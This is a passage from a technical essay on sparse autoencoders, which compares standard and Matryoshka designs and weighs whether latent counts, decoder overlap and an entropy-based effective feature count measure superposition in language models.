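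Different dictionary widths may explain this. If 4,096 latents have to represent 16,384 nearly perpendicular features, each latent represents four on average. A direction shared equally among four perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.5 with each, and the average over all features can't be much higher than 0.5. TopK's 0.83 therefore implies a far wider dictionary than the one in *SynthSAEBench*, assuming the average covers all the true features. The scores also weight rare features differently. An autoencoder with 4,096 latents can get a perfect MCC from the common features alone, while an average over all 16,384 features counts the rarest as much as the most common.

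Sparsity may also have mattered. An L0 of 20 is in the range where *SynthSAEBench* found that Matryoshka autoencoders lose latents, and its own Matryoshka runs used a special auxiliary loss to keep more of them alive. An L0 of 100 is about three times the true number of active features. Nobody has varied these settings one at a time, so the cause of the reversal is still uncertain.

Interference helps explain why recovery was so poor in the 100-dimensional data. If $k$ features of equal strength are active in $n$ dimensions, they typically shift the reading of an inactive feature by $\sqrt{k/n}$ times that strength. This factor is 0.45 for the 100-dimensional data and 0.21 for *SynthSAEBench*. In the 100-dimensional data, about 40 inactive features would therefore look at least as strong as a typical active one, though only 20 features are active. In *SynthSAEBench*, an inactive feature would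 almost never look that strong.

TopK nevertheless learned nearly all the directions in the constant setting, so the task was possible. Korznikov and colleagues attribute its success to the hard limit on every input, which leaves training less room to find other solutions than BatchTopK's limit on the average. TopK also did well in an earlier paper, *Position*, in which Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on 16 features in eight dimensions, with up to three active at once. It had an MCC of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for the original sparsity penalty. They also argue that TopK autoencoders can find a unique dictionary under conditions much like those in the theorem by Peng and colleagues.

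This complicates using Matryoshka autoencoders as a control, because the usual version combines the nested loss with BatchTopK, and a poor result could come from either. On the 100-dimensional data, plain BatchTopK did about as badly as the Matryoshka version, so nesting doesn't seem to have been the main problem. Testing a nested autoencoder with a fixed limit on the number of active features per input would separate the two effects.

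A better encoder alone would probably not help. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (*Stop Probing, Start Coding*, 2026) replaced the autoencoder's encoder with a slower method that works out the active latents separately for each input. This method recovered the active features almost perfectly at every scale tested when it was given the true directions, but it did not close the gap when it used the directions the autoencoder had learned. They conclude that the main difficulty is learning the directions. A feature count also depends on those directions.

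### Counting random directions

Korznikov and colleagues then asked how much of an autoencoder's performance on real activations depends on learning at all. They trained autoencoders on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama 3 8B, with three restricted versions for comparison:

- In the frozen decoder, the latents' directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
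- In the frozen encoder, the directions that determine when each latent fires stay random, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.

With an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a fully trained BatchTopK autoencoder explained 85% of the variance and the soft-frozen version explained 79%. Their average interpretability scores were 0.90 and 0.88, respectively. They scored 0.72 and 0.73 on a test of whether editing latents can change one fact about a subject without changing others. The version with a frozen decoder explained only 57% of the variance, but it came close to the fully trained autoencoder on a test of how well single latents identify a concept, scoring 0.69 compared with 0.72.

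Korznikov and colleagues report that 0.1% of latents were dead in the fully trained autoencoders, 0.5% with a frozen decoder and 1% with a frozen encoder. At those rates, a dictionary of 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B would have about 73,650, 73,360 and 72,990 live latents. All three counts come to about 32 live latents per dimension, even though the directions were random with the frozen decoder and the firing patterns were random with the frozen encoder. A live count this high is therefore not evidence that the network has close to 32 features per dimension.

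The other scores support only limited conclusions. Full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, in 21 of 30 for identifying concepts and in 20 of 30 for editing. The directions of the frozen decoder used in the main results were also not completely arbitrary, because they were drawn from a distribution fitted to real activations.

A soft-frozen decoder can still learn a good deal about the true features. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random starting point can have a cosine of about 0.6 with a true feature, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction in 2,304 dimensions. Such a latent would still fail the usual matching threshold of 0.7. With a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a cosine of only about 0.31 with the feature, explained variance fell to 69% and the editing score to 0.68. These scores are still high, so the criticism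 stands, but it is weaker than the claim that random directions do just as well.

The frozen comparisons covered BatchTopK, JumpReLU and TopK, but not Matryoshka or hierarchical autoencoders. TopK's advantage on synthetic data didn't carry over, since its frozen versions were also competitive with full training. The tests also didn't measure splitting and absorption, where Matryoshka autoencoders differ most from standard ones. If a frozen Matryoshka autoencoder still had one latent per first letter, that would cast doubt on the splitting measure. If it instead split letters as much as a standard autoencoder does, that would be good evidence that the improvement comes from learned directions.

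### More latents than features

A test can show overcounting directly only if the autoencoder has more latents than the data have features. Each extra latent then either never fires, duplicates a feature, combines features or matches none. Any extra latents that fire make the count of live latents too high.

Song and colleagues did this with a TopK autoencoder that had 160 latents for 80 features. The MCC was 0.95, so nearly every feature had a good match. But MCC averages over only as many matched pairs as the smaller of the two numbers, so just 80 of the latents counted towards the score. A researcher who knew only the dictionary could have reported up to 160 features, and the mistake would not have shown up in the MCC, though it would have in uniqueness, which can't exceed 0.5 here.

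The surplus did show up when Song and colleagues compared separate runs, with an MCC of only 0.77 between two learned dictionaries. They explain that several latents can match one feature about equally well, so different runs learn different sets. Disagreement between seeds could therefore be a sign that a dictionary is too wide, but the sign is ambiguous because dictionaries with too few latents disagreed even more. With 80 latents for 800 features, the MCC between runs was 0.60.

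A dictionary can also be too wide for some features and too narrow for others. Song and colleagues divided 800 features into ten equal groups, some more common than others, and trained an autoencoder with 80 latents. The number of latents for each group was roughly proportional to the group's frequency to the power 1.4. If the same rule held with 240 latents, the most common group would get about 113 latents for its 80 features, even though the whole dictionary would have fewer than a third as many latents as features. The experiment could not have shown such a surplus, because it matched latents to features one-to-one. But it suggests that a count on a language model might be too high for common features even if the total is far too low.

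In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) tested autoencoders with the original sparsity penalty on 256 features in 64 dimensions, with some features in parent-child pairs. With 512 latents, on average only 3.6% of the features, or about nine, had their own latent with a cosine similarity to the feature of at least 0.95. In 5 of 20 runs, at least two latents matched the same feature this closely, but no run with 256 latents had such a duplicate. The proportion of parent-child pairs made little difference.

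The result depends heavily on the threshold. The median feature had a cosine similarity of 0.71 with its closest latent, so the usual threshold of 0.7 would have counted about half of the 256 features as found, instead of nine. The autoencoders were also hardly sparse. A typical input contained about six active features but activated about 120 latents, nearly twice the number of dimensions. Splitting or combining features brings little benefit when so many latents are active, so this is a weak test of overcounting in the dictionaries people actually use.

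Plascencia found that doubling the width from 256 to 512 improved recovery from 0.1% of the features to 3.6%. Similarly, *Recovery and Generalization in Over-Realized Dictionary Learning* (2020) shows that searching for more directions than the data contain can improve recovery of the true ones, if the large dictionary is then reduced to the right size. Extra latents may therefore help find features while making the raw count less accurate. For a language model, though, nobody knows the right dictionary size.

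Nobody seems to have published such a test for Matryoshka autoencoders, and Plascencia lists them among the designs still to try. The *SynthSAEBench* data would be well suited to training Matryoshka and BatchTopK autoencoders with 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents at the same L0, then counting the latents left after removing near-duplicates. Since the true number of features stays at 16,384, the growth exponent should be 0 over this range, and any growth would be an artifact. The autoencoders would also need a good F1, because removing near-duplicates would not filter out well-separated random directions. The computation should be manageable, since training one autoencoder with 4,096 latents on these data takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single graphics processor, and Plascencia completed 3,300 smaller runs in about 30 hours of processor time.

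## Whether the architectures imply the same degree of superposition

The degree of superposition is a property of the network, so a standard and a Matryoshka autoencoder trained on the same layer should give the same figure. If they disagree, at least one is wrong. For a language model, researchers can only infer the degree of superposition from the autoencoder's dictionary, using the number of latents per dimension, the overlap between decoder directions, or an effective feature count that gives less weight to rarely used latents.

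### Latents per dimension

The simplest measure divides the number of latents by the number of dimensions. For Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, the five prefixes that Bussmann and colleagues used give these ratios:

| Latents in the prefix | Latents per dimension |
|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.9 |
| 6,144 | 2.7 |
| 14,336 | 6.2 |
| 30,720 | 13.3 |
| 65,536 | 28.4 |

The same trained autoencoder can therefore imply anything from no superposition to 28 features per dimension. The BatchTopK autoencoders in the same experiments also have 65,536 latents, so their ratio is the same, 28.4. The ratios match because the researchers chose both widths, so the match is not evidence about Gemma. Excluding dead latents changes the ratios little when most latents are live. If 1% of one dictionary and 10% of the other were dead, the ratios would be 28.2 and 25.6.

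A less arbitrary rule would be to use the smallest dictionary that reaches a given reconstruction error. By this rule, the Matryoshka design would probably imply more superposition than BatchTopK. It explains slightly less variance at the same width and L0, so it would need more latents to reach the same error, even though it splits features less.

The ratio seems more useful for judging whether there is any superposition at all. For 65,536 latents to represent no more than 2,304 features, over 96% would have to be redundant or meaningless. But even that inference requires evidence that the latents match features, since Korznikov and colleagues obtained about 32 live latents per dimension from a decoder with random directions.

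### Overlap between decoder directions

If a layer has more features than dimensions, their directions can't all be perpendicular, so overlap between latents might reveal superposition. Bussmann and colleagues found that each latent's highest cosine similarity to another latent was, on average, substantially lower in Matryoshka autoencoders than in the standard designs, which they interpret as less feature composition. This doesn't show that Gemma has less superposition, because all the autoencoders describe the same activations.

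As the synthetic data showed, superposition need not cause much overlap. *SynthSAEBench* also gives an exact baseline. For two random directions in $D$ dimensions, the square of the cosine follows a Beta distribution with parameters $1/2$ and $(D-1)/2$. If $B_D$ is its cumulative distribution function, the probability that one direction has an absolute cosine of at most $x$ with each of $N-1$ others is

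$$\left[B_D(x^2)\right]^{N-1}$$

In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, this gives the following averages:

| Number of random directions | Average highest absolute cosine |
|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.08 |
| 65,536 | 0.09 |
| 1 billion | 0.13 |

Random packing gives the same baseline for a standard and a Matryoshka dictionary with 65,536 latents each, so any difference between their averages must come from how the latents are arranged.

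A few distorted latents can easily outweigh the effect of packing on the average highest cosine. Suppose that 90% of the latents have a highest cosine of 0.09 and the other 10% have 0.7, about the value for the absorbed latents in the earlier example. The average is then 0.15, which random packing would reach only with trillions of directions. Estimating the number of features from this average would give an absurdly high answer, and reducing absorption would lower the estimate enormously without changing the network.

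Low overlap between feature directions is not good evidence against superposition. A layer of 100 dimensions could store 200 features as 100 pairs with opposite directions, each pair perpendicular to all the others. Each feature's highest signed cosine with any other feature would be 0, the same as without superposition, but its highest absolute cosine would be 1. Researchers should therefore report both the signed and absolute values.

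It is also unclear how much the latents in a faithful dictionary should overlap. Features with related meanings may have similar directions in the network itself, so a design that makes its latents more perpendicular could remove some of the network's own structure along with the artifacts.

### Overlap between latents that fire together

Two overlapping latents affect each other's contributions to a reconstruction only if they fire on the same input. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, therefore weight the overlap by how often and how strongly the latents fire together. For latents $i$ and $j$ with values $z_i$ and $z_j$ and decoder directions of length 1, they define effective interference as

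$$I_{ij} = (d_i \cdot d_j)\,\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs. A positive value means that the two contributions partly reinforce each other, and a negative value means that they partly cancel.

This measure handles complete absorption well. The parent and child latents have a cosine of 0.71 but never fire together, so their effective interference is 0, as it should be for perpendicular features. With partial absorption, the measure overstates interference. In the earlier toy experiment where the parent latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1, the interaction between the two latents' contributions accounts for 17% of the reconstruction's squared length, although the true features don't interact.

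Costa and Tolooshams come closest to comparing the architectures directly. They trained TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, each with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 40. In all four designs, overlap across the whole dictionary increased during training, while effective interference fell from an early peak. When the encoder and decoder could learn separate directions, as in most autoencoders, positive and negative interactions together amounted to roughly 40–50% of the reconstruction's average squared length, and their net effect to about 15–25%.

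These figures were broadly similar across the four designs, but they don't show that the designs imply the same degree of superposition. Costa and Tolooshams decline to rank the designs by interference and note that splitting and absorption can change the measure. Partial absorption alone could produce a net effect of the size they found.

Their experiments also show that overlap depends on details of the encoder. When each latent's encoder had to use the same direction as its decoder, with no bias term, latents that often fired together became almost perpendicular. Many such pairs had positive overlap when the encoder could learn its own directions. Both versions used the same sparsity rule, so even two BatchTopK autoencoders could give different overlaps for the same layer.

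### The effective feature count

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, propose a count based on how much the autoencoder uses each latent. They add up each latent's values over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents. If $p_i$ is the share of latent $i$, the effective feature count is

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

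$H$ is the Shannon entropy, which is highest when all the shares are equal. The degree of superposition is $F/N$, where $N$ is the number of neurons or dimensions in the layer.

Suppose a layer has four dimensions and its autoencoder has six live latents. If each latent has one sixth of the total activation, then $F = 6$ and $F/N = 1.5$. If the shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, then $H$ is about 1.49, $F$ is 4.4 and $F/N$ is 1.1. All six latents are still live, but the rarely used ones add little to $F$. $F$ is one of the Hill numbers, a family of measures that ecologists use to count species. The number of live latents is another, and it gives the rarest latent as much weight as the most common. A third gives common latents more weight than $F$ does, and equals 3.6 here.

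In the main validation, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 small networks that compress 20 features into five neurons, with features ranging from almost always present to almost always absent. They calculated a reference value for superposition directly from each network's weights, then trained an autoencoder with 40 latents on its activations. The autoencoder's effective count had a correlation of 0.94 with the reference. This shows that the measure tracks differences in superposition when the autoencoder stays the same, but its absolute values could still be wrong, because doubling every estimate would leave the correlation unchanged.

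They also tested whether $F$ levels off as the dictionary grows. The network had 64 hidden neurons and learned three parity tasks, working out whether a particular four bits of each input contained an odd number of ones. The dictionaries ranged from half to 16 times the number of neurons. With a sparsity penalty of at least 0.1, the count levelled off, but with a penalty of 0.01 it grew over the whole range. A penalty of 10 suppressed the features entirely.

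Bereska and colleagues attribute the growth under a weak penalty to feature splitting. This seems to conflict with the results for language models, where stronger sparsity gave more splitting. A weak penalty could also raise $F$ by letting many latents fire weakly on each input, without splitting any feature. And a strong penalty could produce a plateau by silencing latents that a wider dictionary would otherwise use. Since the penalty determines whether there is a plateau, a plateau alone doesn't establish a true feature count.

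Better evidence comes from transformers that perform simple tasks, such as reversing a sequence. The reversal transformer had 45 dimensions, and autoencoders with 100 latents gave an effective count $F$ of only about 12. When Bereska and colleagues compressed the network, $F/N$ rose to about 1 and levelled off, and with further compression the network began to fail at its task.

The results for language models are less clear. Bereska and colleagues applied the measure to existing autoencoders with 32,768 latents for Pythia-70M, which has 512 dimensions. For one early MLP layer, they report 21,000 active latents and an $F$ of 5,600, or about 11 per dimension. But the caption of their plot gives a peak of 10,000 features for the same layer, which they describe as 20 times the number of neurons, and they do not explain the difference. Counting active latents gives 41 per dimension, a third estimate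 of superposition for the same autoencoder.

### Why an effective count can differ between architectures

Bereska and colleagues call their framework "architecture-agnostic" and expect better autoencoders to make it more accurate. $F$ requires only the latents' values, so it can be calculated for a Matryoshka autoencoder. But comparing the result with a standard autoencoder's is harder to justify. Bereska and colleagues warn that absolute counts vary with the autoencoder, and they recommend comparing different networks under identical settings. A test of architectures instead keeps the network the same and changes the autoencoder.

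The examples of absorption, splitting and composition show how the comparison can go wrong. Suppose every feature has strength 1 when present. In the absorption example, the parent occurs alone in 40% of inputs and with each of its three children in 20%. In the other two, the punctuation marks are all equally common, as are the colours and the shapes. None of the networks uses superposition.

| Example | Dimensions | $F$ for a faithful dictionary | $F$ for the distorted dictionary |
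|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | 4 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Splitting | 4 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Composition | 7 | 6.9 | 12.0 |

Absorption raises $F$ because it takes activity away from the most heavily used latent, which makes the shares more equal. Preventing it would lower $F$ by about a quarter in the first example, even though both dictionaries have four latents. Preventing splitting would raise $F$ in the second example. In the third, the composed dictionary has an $F/N$ of 1.7, so a value above 1 does not establish superposition.

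A value below 1 does not rule out superposition either. For example, suppose a layer stores 200 features in 100 dimensions, and 20 of the features account for 80% of the activation. If activation is split equally among those 20 and equally among the other 180, $F$ is only 51. Bereska and colleagues describe $F$ as the minimum number of neurons that could encode the features without interference. But if the 200 features can vary independently, storing them linearly without overlap takes 200 dimensions, however rarely some of them occur. Shannon's theorem concerns the average length of messages, which does not determine how many dimensions independent features need.

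Matryoshka training also affects the shares by making latents in the inner prefixes fire much more often. In the autoencoder with 36,864 latents, the five prefixes had about 22, 25, 27, 29 and 32 active latents per input. If latents in every group have similar average strengths, $F$ can be at most about 9,100, or four per dimension, although the autoencoder has 16 latents per dimension. $F$ reaches this maximum only if the latents within each group are equally active. A standard dictionary also has common and rare latents, so its $F$ might not be higher. But if the Matryoshka autoencoder does have a lower $F$, the heavy use of its inner latents might be the only reason.

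How an autoencoder enforces sparsity also matters. Bereska and colleagues justify using shares of activation by arguing that the original sparsity penalty makes latents compete for a limited total. The usual Matryoshka design uses TopK or BatchTopK, which have no such penalty, so this argument does not apply to it.

The penalty also changes the shares directly. Under their loss, it lowers the best value for a latent with a direction of length 1 by $\lambda/2$, if the other latents stay the same. (Their appendix instead divides the latent's contribution by $\lambda$, which doesn't follow from the loss.) Suppose two latents would have average values of 1 and 0.2 without the penalty, and the penalty reduces both by 0.1 whenever they fire. If both fire on every input, the weaker latent's share falls from 17% to 10%, and $F$ falls from 1.57 to 1.38. A TopK autoencoder with the same two latents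 would give 1.57.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured this shrinkage in small autoencoders. Bal kept the same latents active and optimized their values, which increased them by 22.5% under the original penalty but changed them by only 0.05% under TopK. The difference in $F$ would depend on whether weak latents had shrunk more than strong ones.

In hierarchical autoencoders, latents' values can also be on different scales. Doubling the length of a latent's decoder direction and halving its value leaves the reconstruction the same but changes the latent's share. In the design by Muchane and colleagues, a child's value passes through two further matrices before it affects the reconstruction, so one can't compare it directly with the parent's value. Multiplying each value by the length of the vector it contributes would fix this. Bereska and colleagues also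 expect their measure to work best when the representation is relatively flat, but Matryoshka and hierarchical designs are most useful when it is not.

They suggest using Matryoshka autoencoders in future work to find features that stay linked across several levels of detail and count each linked group once. This could reduce the effect of splitting on $F$, but they have not tested it.

### Superposition caused by too little training

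A measure of superposition can also be misleading if training stopped too early. Bal trained small networks to reproduce 20 features from a hidden layer of 20 dimensions. Every feature can have its own perpendicular direction, so the network has no need for superposition. The test used a measure of how much of a dimension each feature has to itself:

$$D_i = \frac{\|W_i\|^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

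Here $W_i$ is the vector that represents feature $i$ in the network's weights. $D_i$ is 1 for a unit-length feature perpendicular to all the others, and 0.5 for each of two unit-length features that point in opposite directions. Bal counted a feature as superposed if its $D_i$ was between 0.1 and 0.9.

After 1,500 training steps, about 8% of the features appeared superposed when each was absent from 95% of inputs, and about 82% when each was absent from 99%. After 8,000 steps, none did. Rare features appear in few training examples, so the network takes longer to separate them.

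The network in this experiment was undertrained, so the overlap really was in its weights, but it would have been wrong to conclude that the network needed superposition to store its features. An undertrained autoencoder could add overlap that the network doesn't have, especially if the dictionary is wide and gets no more training data than a narrow one.

### A direct comparison

No published study seems to compare standard and Matryoshka autoencoders on one language-model layer using all three measures at several widths. Costa and Tolooshams report dead latents for each run, so readers can compare live latents, but they varied the width only for TopK. Bereska and colleagues used only standard autoencoders.

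Such a study could train BatchTopK, Matryoshka and Tree SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, at widths of 16,384, 32,768, 65,536 and 131,072 latents. The Matryoshka SAEs should also use BatchTopK, so that they differ from the plain BatchTopK ones only in the nested loss. They would need two versions, one with the same inner prefixes at every width and one with prefixes that grow in proportion to the dictionary. Five seeds per setting would require 80 SAEs at a single L0.

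All designs should have the same L0 at every width, such as 80, counting both parents and children. At a given width, they should train on the same tokens in the same order. The number of tokens should grow with the width, so that an average latent gets as much training in a wide dictionary as in a narrow one. If the narrowest dictionary uses 500 million tokens, the widest needs 4 billion. Rare latents may need more, so researchers should check that the counts have stopped changing before training ends.

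The evaluation would then measure each dictionary on the same new text:

1. For latents per dimension, count the live latents, remove duplicates, and note how many recur across seeds.
2. For overlap, calculate the average highest cosine, both signed and absolute, and compare the absolute version with the baseline for the same number of random directions.
3. For the effective count, calculate $F$ from the size of each latent's contribution to the reconstruction.

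Latents should count as duplicates only if they have similar directions and fire on the same inputs. Bal found that even in a well-trained toy autoencoder, 2 of 22 features had a latent that closely matched their direction but never fired for them. This can happen when two features have opposite directions and the matching ignores the sign. Researchers should also compare the designs at equal reconstruction error, since an autoencoder could have fewer distinct latents because it leaves more of the activations unexplained.

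The experiment also needs a case with no superposition. It could use synthetic data with 2,304 perpendicular features in 2,304 dimensions, including parents with children and sets of independent features that might lead to composition in an autoencoder. Random directions would not be suitable, because with 2,304 of them, each direction's highest absolute cosine with any other averages about 0.08. A second synthetic test could use the *SynthSAEBench* data, where the true ratio is 21.3. In both tests, some dictionaries must have more latents than features. Researchers could also calculate $F$ from the true feature strengths, which would give the correct value for each dictionary to match.

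The possible explanations predict different counts of distinct, recurring latents:

| Explanation | Gemma-2-2B | No superposition (true ratio 1) | Known superposition (true ratio 21.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The standard count reflects real features | Both designs give similar counts, and most latents match one to one | Both level off near 1 | Both level off near 21 |
| Standard autoencoders inflate the count | The standard count is higher and grows faster | Only the standard ratio exceeds 1 | Only the standard ratio exceeds 21 |
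| Matryoshka autoencoders suppress real features | The Matryoshka count is lower | The Matryoshka ratio stays below 1 | The Matryoshka ratio stays below 21 |
| The counts mainly reflect dictionary width | Both counts keep growing | Both exceed 1 | Both exceed 21 |

Results from Gemma alone can't distinguish the second explanation from the third, because both predict a lower count for the Matryoshka autoencoder. The synthetic tests can, if the latents match the true features well. On Gemma, researchers could also remove the standard latents that have no Matryoshka counterpart. If these latents recur across seeds and removing them clearly worsens the model's predictions, the Matryoshka autoencoder has probably lost real features. This could happen if its shared latents make the penalty for separate child latents outweigh their benefit, as the thresholds from Zhang and colleagues predict.

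Overlap and $F$ would help to explain a difference in counts. If the standard autoencoder inflates its count through composition, both should be too high in the case with no superposition. If a Matryoshka autoencoder suppresses child features, its $F$ should be below the value calculated from the true strengths. The total counts might agree by coincidence if standard autoencoders use too many latents for common features and too few for rare ones, so the synthetic tests should count common and rare features separately.

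Researchers could do a smaller version without training anything new, because the public SAEBench collection already includes both designs for this layer at three widths. Measuring live latents, overlap and $F$ on the same text would show whether the designs diverge as the dictionaries grow. But undertraining of the wider dictionaries could explain part of any change with width.
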